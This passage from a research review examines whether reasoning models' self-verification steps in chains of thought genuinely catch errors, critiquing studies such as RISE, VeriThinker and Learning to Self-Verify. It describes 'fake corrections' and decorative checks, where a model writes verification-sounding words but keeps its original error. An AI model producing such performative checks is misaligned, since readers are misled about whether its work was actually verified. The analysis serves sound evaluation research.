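|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 |

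The check hardly matters when the earlier text is sound, but it often keeps the answer correct when that text contains errors. Its score is (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. If both values in the bottom row were 0.10, the score would be 0.005, and Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. Altering the earlier text therefore helps to distinguish a check that confirms sound work from one that does nothing.

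Zhao and colleagues scored eleven models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were calculations. Some were verification steps, but they don't report what share of verification steps were decorative. In one example, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", recalculated it with more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Every step of the recheck scored below 0.005.

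A check that works can also get a low score. Suppose the model first gets 828, finds that it leaves a remainder of 27, and then keeps searching until it reaches 805. The check still fails if 27 is changed to 25. And if the model has to answer right after the check, it hasn't found 805 yet with either remainder, so the probability of 805 stays low. The check could therefore score close to zero even though it led to the correction.

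A high score doesn't prove that a check works either. The model might copy 805 from the check because the earlier text has become unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues also studied cases where the model wrote a correct check but followed earlier errors to a wrong answer. They added the average difference in hidden states between high-scoring and low-scoring steps to the hidden states of the ignored check. At the best layer, this corrected about 51% of the answers, which suggests that the model could have used the check but didn't. They report no comparison with random changes for this test, but in a related test, random changes corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers, so part of the 51% could come from disturbing the model in any way.

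### Removing or adding a check

Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, which removed all later checks at once. The table's last column shows what share of the resulting errors the full chain of thought avoids, minus any new errors it introduces.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning (% right) | Stopped at first candidate (% right) | Net share of errors avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
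| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 19 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 17 |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 30 |
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 54 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 14 |
| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 | 20 |

This is some of the best evidence that later reasoning helps, especially on MATH500, where it prevents about half of the errors. But the table probably overstates the benefit. The average loss of 3.8 points is larger than the gain from reflection that Kang and colleagues measured in any of the eight models. A small model selected the stopping points and may sometimes have misclassified an intermediate result as a candidate answer.

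Jiang and colleagues used a more cautious stopping rule. At regular intervals, they sampled 12 current answers from the model with each of four different prompts, and they stopped when the same answer made up at least 60% of the samples under every prompt. On MATH500, this rule alone cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 44%, while accuracy went from 95.9% to 96.0%. The two groups used different settings, but their results suggest that later checks help mainly while the answer is still unsettled.

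When Li and colleagues replaced the text of confabulated steps that fitted none of their other categories, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Unlike the stable answers in the 314 responses, this result doesn't follow from the selection rule, and it is good evidence that the final answers didn't need those steps. But removing a check that confirmed a correct answer wouldn't lower accuracy either.

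They also tried the reverse, adding a prompt that began "Wait, let me verify each step" to a finished chain of thought and letting the model continue. On 40 questions from each benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 27.5% to 77.5% on logical deduction, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA, another logic benchmark. Wording that sounds like verification can evidently trigger reasoning that changes answers, which can raise or lower accuracy.

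Some of the gains may come from the extra room to finish an answer. Llama rose from 0% to 40% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, so its first responses had probably failed to give a usable answer. A second pass of the same length without an instruction to verify would have separated the effect of extra room from the effect of checking.

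### Planting an error

The most direct test is to put a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In the remainder problem, a researcher could change the remainder of 20 in the derivation to 19. The model would then get k = 1 and the answer 93, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 89 but is not a multiple of 23. The model's check works if it corrects the slip, or divides 93 by 23 and goes back to the derivation, but not if it writes "let me verify" and keeps 93.

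None of the four studies runs this test in full. Zhao and colleagues alter the earlier numbers, but they force an answer before the model can continue reasoning. Jiang and colleagues let it continue, but they tell it that something is wrong. They took errors that Qwen3-8B had made early in its reasoning and inserted prompts signalling a mistake at different points. The model's reactions depended on whether the prompt came during its first solution or a later one:

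| Reaction to the signal | First solution (%) | Later solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1 | 4.7 |
| Fake correction | 32.4 | 64.2 |
| Refusal to correct | 0.5 | 31.1 |

The 4.7% is what remains after the two reported failures. In a fake correction, the model edits the text but continues to reason from the original error. The rate of fake corrections therefore directly measures words that only sound like a check. Fake corrections made up a third of reactions even in the first solution.

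The 67.1% shows that the model could often repair an error that someone pointed out, but not how often it would have found the error unaided, as in-chain checking requires. The drop in later solutions could reflect worse checking, but by then the model had also written much more text that relied on the error.

Jiang and colleagues also don't report what happens when the signal is false. When Kumar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Flash that its solution might contain an error, the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. A model that changes its reasoning whenever it is told it made a mistake would do well when the mistake is real, even if it couldn't tell true reports from false ones.

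### What a convincing test must include

- Chains with a planted error and matching chains without one, to measure repairs and false alarms separately.
- Errors that the model might have made itself, both before and after the first candidate answer. Clumsy alterations may be easier to spot.
- No hint that anything is wrong, and enough room for the model to continue to a final answer.
- A way of choosing steps that doesn't depend on whether the answer or its probability changed.
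- A control with the same number of extra tokens but no check, so that longer reasoning doesn't pass for better checking.
- The same planted errors for every model in the comparison, because a stronger solver otherwise leaves itself different mistakes to find.

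## What verification training changes inside the chain of thought

The planted-error test described above would show whether practice at judging solutions improves the checks a model makes without being asked. One study of verification training has run a version of this test, and another has measured how a model reacts to a mistake in its own reasoning. RISE and Critique-Coder, which mixed judging with solving, relied on the frequency of certain words and the length of the reasoning, which are weaker evidence.

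### Counting "verify" in RISE

Liu and colleagues searched their models' solutions for "verify", "verifying", "recheck", "validate" and "re-evaluate". They compared the share of responses containing at least one of these words, and the accuracy of those responses, with the same figures after solving-only training. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Responses with a keyword, solving-only (%) | Responses with a keyword, RISE (%) | Accuracy of those responses, solving-only (%) | Accuracy of those responses, RISE (%) |
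|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7.75 | 7.80 | 20.26 | 23.55 |
| 3B | 7.85 | 8.94 | 20.03 | 21.69 |
| 7B | 5.45 | 6.50 | 26.68 | 33.22 |

The paper gives the increases in frequency as 0.05, 1.09 and 1.05 "absolute", which are percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each model answered them eight times, so every percentage for that test should match a whole number of responses out of 240, and they all do. For the largest model, 5.00% is 12 responses and 7.92% is 19. The increases of 1.09 and 1.05 therefore mean that RISE added a keyword to about one response in a hundred.

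Even this increase is uncertain for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its frequencies on AMC 2023, 14.29% and 18.18%, are probably a copying error, because they are identical to its accuracies there and neither corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 320. Excluding AMC 2023 reduces the increase from 1.09 points to 0.4. The smallest model's OlympiadBench figures are also the same for frequency and accuracy.

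Accuracy among the responses with a keyword rose by 3.3, 1.7 and 6.5 points. Nearly all of the 6.5-point gain, which was for the 7-billion-parameter model, comes from AMC 2023. The percentages there imply that 2 of 23 such responses were right after solving-only training and 10 of 26 after RISE. Since each problem has eight responses, a single problem could account for most of that difference. If we pool the responses from all five benchmarks instead of averaging the five percentages, the model's accuracy rises from 36.7% to 39.7%.

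Even a larger and steadier gain in accuracy among responses containing words like "verify" wouldn't show better checking, because training can change which responses contain them. Suppose a model's checks never change an answer. It writes "verify" in 50 responses to hard problems, of which 20% are right, and in 10 responses to easy problems, of which 90% are right. If training leads it to write "verify" in ten more responses to easy problems, also 90% right, accuracy among responses with the word rises from 32% to 40% only because more of them are to easy problems.

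The words seem to cluster on hard problems. For the largest RISE model, responses that contained them were right 33.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for all its responses. The words are also too rare to explain much of RISE's improvement in solving. A gain of 6.5 points in 6.5% of responses adds about 0.4 points to overall accuracy, while this model gained 1.2 points overall.

Liu and colleagues also counted a broader set of words, including "wait", "however" and "alternatively". The average count, divided by the size of the test set, rose from 0.25 to 0.28, from 0.23 to 0.25 and from 0.21 to 0.26 at the three sizes. This count is weaker evidence than the first because the words are more general.

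Some systems already check their work so often that the frequency can hardly increase. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Agents built on ten different models almost always tested or inspected their finished work without being instructed to. When nearly every run includes a check, good checkers differ from bad ones only in which errors they catch or miss.

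### The checks of 222 and 2220

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that asks for the least positive multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on solving answered 222, because 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3. It then wrote that it would verify this, confirmed that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6, and kept the answer. But a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, so it has to end in 0. The check missed the mistake because it only repeated the tests for divisibility by 2 and 3 that had led to the answer.

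The RISE model answered 2220 and confirmed that the number ends in 0 and that its digits add up to 6, a multiple of 3. This check could have caught a wrong answer such as 222, which doesn't end in 0.

The check didn't correct anything, though, because the model had already reached 2220. A model that knows the right conditions can use them both to find the answer and to confirm it, so the example could reflect better solving just as well as better checking. The model also concludes that 2220 is the smallest multiple of 30 with the right digits, but the check shows only that it is a multiple of 30. A more informative test would be to give both models the reasoning that leads to 222 and see which of them rejects it.

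### Longer reasoning and more comments

Ruan and colleagues found that Critique-Coder wrote longer reasoning on LiveCodeBench than the solving-only model and put more explanatory comments in its programs. They take the longer reasoning as confirmation that practicing critique improves both reasoning and critique.

The extra text might contain useful checks, but it might equally contain repeated checks, more attempts at a solution or longer reasoning that leads to the same program. Critique practice could also make the reasoning longer directly, because the model learns to reason at length about each program it judges. To show that the model checks its work better, the researchers would need to measure how often the extra reasoning turned a wrong program into a right one.

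The comments are even less informative. They are part of the finished program, and a comment can clearly describe what a line is supposed to do whether or not the line is correct. People who often explain code tend to annotate it, and a model trained to explain why programs work or fail may have picked up the same habit.

In another experiment, they measured the effect of further reasoning by making the 4-billion-parameter Critique-Coder continue past its usual stopping point. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 rose from 59.0% to 62.0% after four extensions, so the additional reasoning fixed more programs than it broke. But they report this only for Critique-Coder, and a model trained only on solving might have gained as much from the same extensions.

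### Planting errors in the reasoning

In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues come much closer to testing checking inside the chain of thought. They collected 1,545 problems from several benchmarks, along with solutions by the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 rewrote each solution as an unfinished piece of reasoning, varying the number of steps and inserting mistakes. The models under test then received each problem with its flawed reasoning and had to continue to a final answer, without being told that anything was wrong.

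The model trained only on judging recovered significantly more often than the untrained model or the one trained only on solving. Training on solving barely improved recovery. Chen and colleagues plot the success rates but don't give the numbers in the text, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The size of the advantage in the planted-error test matters because a model can recover without finding the mistake, by ignoring the flawed steps and solving the problem again. The test probably uses almost all of the 1,547 problems in the six benchmarks used elsewhere in the paper. If we weight the paper's ordinary solving scores by benchmark size, the judging-only models score 1.4, 3.9 and 1.9 points higher than the solving-only models at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Better solving alone could therefore explain an advantage of a few points in the planted-error test, but not a much larger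 one.

The token limit could also have hurt the solving-only model's performance. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 7,053 tokens per response on AIME 2024, with a limit of 10,240, so some responses probably hit the limit. If the same limit applied here, some of the responses counted as failures to recover might have been unfinished.

Chen and colleagues don't report the same test with sound reasoning, so the model may just have become more likely to judge any reasoning wrong. Half of the solutions it judged in training were wrong, which could have caused this.

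A model that often abandoned sound work would probably solve fewer problems, so the judging-only model's normal accuracy is some evidence that it doesn't reject correct steps too often. But it wrote those steps itself, whereas in the planted-error test it reads steps that another model has rewritten, which is closer to the verification prompts it trained on. A model might be more likely to reject reasoning supplied in a prompt than its own.

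The result also comes from a model rewarded only for its verdicts. Chen and colleagues don't report the test for the models that alternated between judging and solving, or for those that did both in every step, so it is unclear whether recovery still improves when judging is only part of the training, as in RISE and Critique-Coder.

### When VeriThinker writes "Wait"

Long reasoning models often keep rechecking answers that are already right, the opposite problem from the model that accepted 222. In *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this rechecking by training such models to judge solutions. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the model learned to reproduce a given response and did not explore its own critiques.

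They argue that a model effectively classifies its work as right or wrong each time it decides whether to reflect. If it classified its work more accurately, it would skip needless checks and keep the useful ones.

To build the training data, five small models without long reasoning wrote solutions to about 300,000 problems. The researchers dropped the problems that all five models got right or all five got wrong, and kept around 350,000 solutions to the rest. The model learned to answer a right solution with "Yes, I'm sure that every step is absolutely correct" and a wrong one with a fixed sentence saying that there might be mistakes. It never wrote a critique, and training adjusted only the probability of these fixed sentences.

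The trained models then solved problems in the ordinary way. The table gives averages over MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10,407 | 7,264 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9,554 | 6,327 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10,928 | 8,265 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

Fine-tuning the first model on shortened solutions, a more common way to save tokens, cut its output slightly further, to 6,864 tokens, but lowered its accuracy to 57.5%. VeriThinker therefore seems to have removed text that the model didn't need. The method did not work well for smaller reasoning models, such as one with 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy was hard to maintain as their reasoning got shorter.

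To see when the models check their work, Chen, Ma and colleagues took 50 MATH500 problems that the original 7-billion-parameter model had solved correctly. They cut each solution just before the first "Wait" and measured how likely each model was to write "Wait" next. After this correct reasoning, the VeriThinker model and the model trained on shortened solutions were both much less likely to write it than the original.

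They then put a mistake into each extract, for example by changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 3 × 7 = 27. The model trained on shortened solutions was still much less likely than the original to write "Wait", but the VeriThinker model was about 1% more likely than the original to do so. VeriThinker training had therefore made the model less likely to write "Wait" after sound reasoning, but not after a mistake. Neither general suspicion nor a general preference for short responses can explain that pattern.

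The choice of extracts may exaggerate the first part of the result. Each extract ends where the original model wrote "Wait", so that model's probability of writing it there was probably unusually high, and almost any change to the model would tend to lower it. This effect should be weaker for extracts containing a mistake, because the original model did not write "Wait" after the altered text. The model trained on shortened solutions is a useful control, since its probability fell both with and without the mistake. A better test would be to cut some solutions at points where the original model did not write "Wait".

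The experiment also doesn't show whether the model found the mistake after writing "Wait", which at most begins a check. The test in *Learning to Self-Verify* partly measures this.

Changes in length show a similar pattern. On MATH500 questions that the trained model answered correctly, its reasoning was 41% shorter than the original model's, compared with 8% on questions it got wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues see this as further evidence that the model keeps its checks for faulty reasoning. But questions it gets wrong are usually harder, and a model that wrote less on easy questions would produce the same pattern. The 8% is also based on only about 26 of the 500 questions, given the reported accuracy of 94.8%. The two percentages can't both be reductions in total tokens, because the total for MATH500 fell by 44%, more than in either group. They may be averages of the change on each question.

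### What the labels taught

Practice at giving one-sentence verdicts might simply have taught the VeriThinker model to be brief. To test this, Chen, Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same solutions with five sets of responses:

| Response to a right or wrong solution | Effect on reasoning length in MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The original sentences | Much shorter |
| The original sentences, reversed | Much shorter |
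| "Yes" or "No" | Much shorter |
| "North" or "South" | Much shorter |
| The original sentences, assigned at random | No compression |

Accuracy held steady or rose slightly in the four versions that shortened the reasoning. The random version had the same short responses but did not shorten the reasoning, so the habit of giving a brief verdict can't alone explain the change. Learning to say "Yes" to everything can't explain why the reversed version dropped its checks, since that model learned to say "No" to right solutions.

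Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that the model learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, regardless of the labels it has to use. This explanation is incomplete, because the model can't tell from the labels "North" and "South" which group needs checking. Presumably it already tended to write "Wait" when something looked wrong, and training made it better at telling right work from wrong. They report the "Wait" experiment for only one verification-trained model, so extending this explanation to the other versions is a guess.

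Random labels are also a fairly weak control. They contain no pattern, so the model has nothing more to learn from them once it has learned the two sentences. Training on any label that depends on the content of the solution might have shortened the reasoning, even one unrelated to correctness, such as whether the solution uses geometry. The five models that wrote the solutions also differed in ability, so with the real labels, the trained model could have improved its verdicts by recognising the style of the weaker ones.

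### Why the reasoning grew in some studies and shrank in others

The four studies appear to disagree about whether judging practice produces more checking or less, but they compare different things:

| Study | Judging practice | Comparison | Change in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One prompt in nine, with brief critiques | Solving-only training | Keywords in up to about one more response in 100 |
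| Ruan and colleagues | One prompt in five, with long reasoning | Solving-only training | Longer reasoning |
| Chen and colleagues | All rewarded responses | Solving-only training | 24%, 41% and 74% fewer tokens, by model size |
| Chen, Ma and colleagues | All training responses, each a fixed verdict | The same model before training | 24% to 34% fewer tokens |

The largest reduction in response length, 74%, is in *Learning to Self-Verify*. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per response after judging practice and 4,458 after solving practice. Chen and colleagues attribute this to more precise checking, which lets the model avoid redundant or fake verification. But their table of lengths compares only the two trained models, so it doesn't show whether judging practice shortened the responses or solving practice lengthened them.

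VeriThinker reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 635 tokens on MATH500 without further training. Chen and colleagues, a different group, started from the same model and sampled at the same temperature, and they report 783 tokens after judging practice and 2,437 after solving practice. Judging practice seems to have made the responses about a quarter longer, while solving practice made them nearly four times as long. The two groups may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The judging-only model therefore gave short responses mainly because it avoided the growth that came with solving practice.

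That growth may not consist of checking. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) cites a study of ten base models in which longer responses and verification behaviour did not reliably appear together. It also cites the length bias in standard GRPO described earlier. Chen and colleagues used a modified version of GRPO that may weaken this bias, so other causes probably contributed to the growth in their models.

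VeriThinker's reduction is a different effect, since it is measured against each model's own earlier version. The starting models wrote thousands of tokens per problem, including many needless checks. The same training shortened the average response of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reasons briefly, only from 635 to 577 tokens on MATH500. RISE started from base models that seldom wrote "verify", so training had more room to add checks than to remove them.

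Even perfect measurements of the amount of checking wouldn't show whether it had improved. Let p be the share of candidate answers that are right, and let u and v be the chances that the model checks a right answer and a wrong one. The share of answers it checks is

$$pu + (1-p)v$$

Suppose a model at first checks half of its answers, right or wrong, and then learns to check 20% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. If 90% of its answers are right, the share it checks falls from 50% to 26%. If only 20% are right, the share rises to 68%. The same improvement in judgement reduces checking on easy problems and increases it on hard ones, so we can't tell from a change in total checking whether judgement improved unless we also know how the change divides between right and wrong answers.

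### Later tests of recovery

Work from 2026 adds evidence, though most of it doesn't test models trained by reinforcement learning to judge solutions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a verification phase that begins when a model's progress at solving stalls. The developers found that this phase sped up training and improved solving, but, as with correction training, better solving alone doesn't show that the model's checks improved.

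*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that as models improved at solving, they also became better at judging a final answer on its own, but their ability to judge a full chain of thought could decline. A model that practises judging might therefore beat a solving-only baseline partly by avoiding this decline, so the comparison with the untrained model in the planted-error test is valuable. A model trained to use tools over many turns judged full chains of thought much better than other models trained on a single kind of task, so verification prompts may not be the only way to develop this skill.

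Recovery can also happen without any visible correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of ordinary reasoning models and found cases where the reasoning stayed wrong but the final answer was right. A classifier using the models' internal activations could partly separate these cases from failures. *Learning to Self-Verify* measures success by the final answer, so its successes may include such recoveries. These recoveries help a user who wants the answer, but they leave the error in place for someone who reads the reasoning.

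*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) includes a pilot test of how well models recover from flawed reasoning after training on corrections. A copy of the model that could see the right solution continued from the flawed reasoning and corrected it. The researchers kept the corrections that led to a right answer and trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict them without seeing the solution.

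The models became steadily better at predicting corrections for new questions. But when they had to continue from the flawed reasoning themselves, all three versions of the training left them less accurate than ordinary self-distillation did, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. The test had only 25 new questions for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one. The result fits the fine-tuning experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which more examples of corrected errors didn't improve recovery.

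Both experiments trained models to imitate corrections, while *Learning to Self-Verify* rewarded a model for its own verdicts. Imitation may teach a model what a correction looks like without teaching it to detect when one is needed. A verdict task requires the model to tell correct work from incorrect work, which might explain why recovery improved in that paper. However, none of these studies compared the two kinds of training on the same planted errors.
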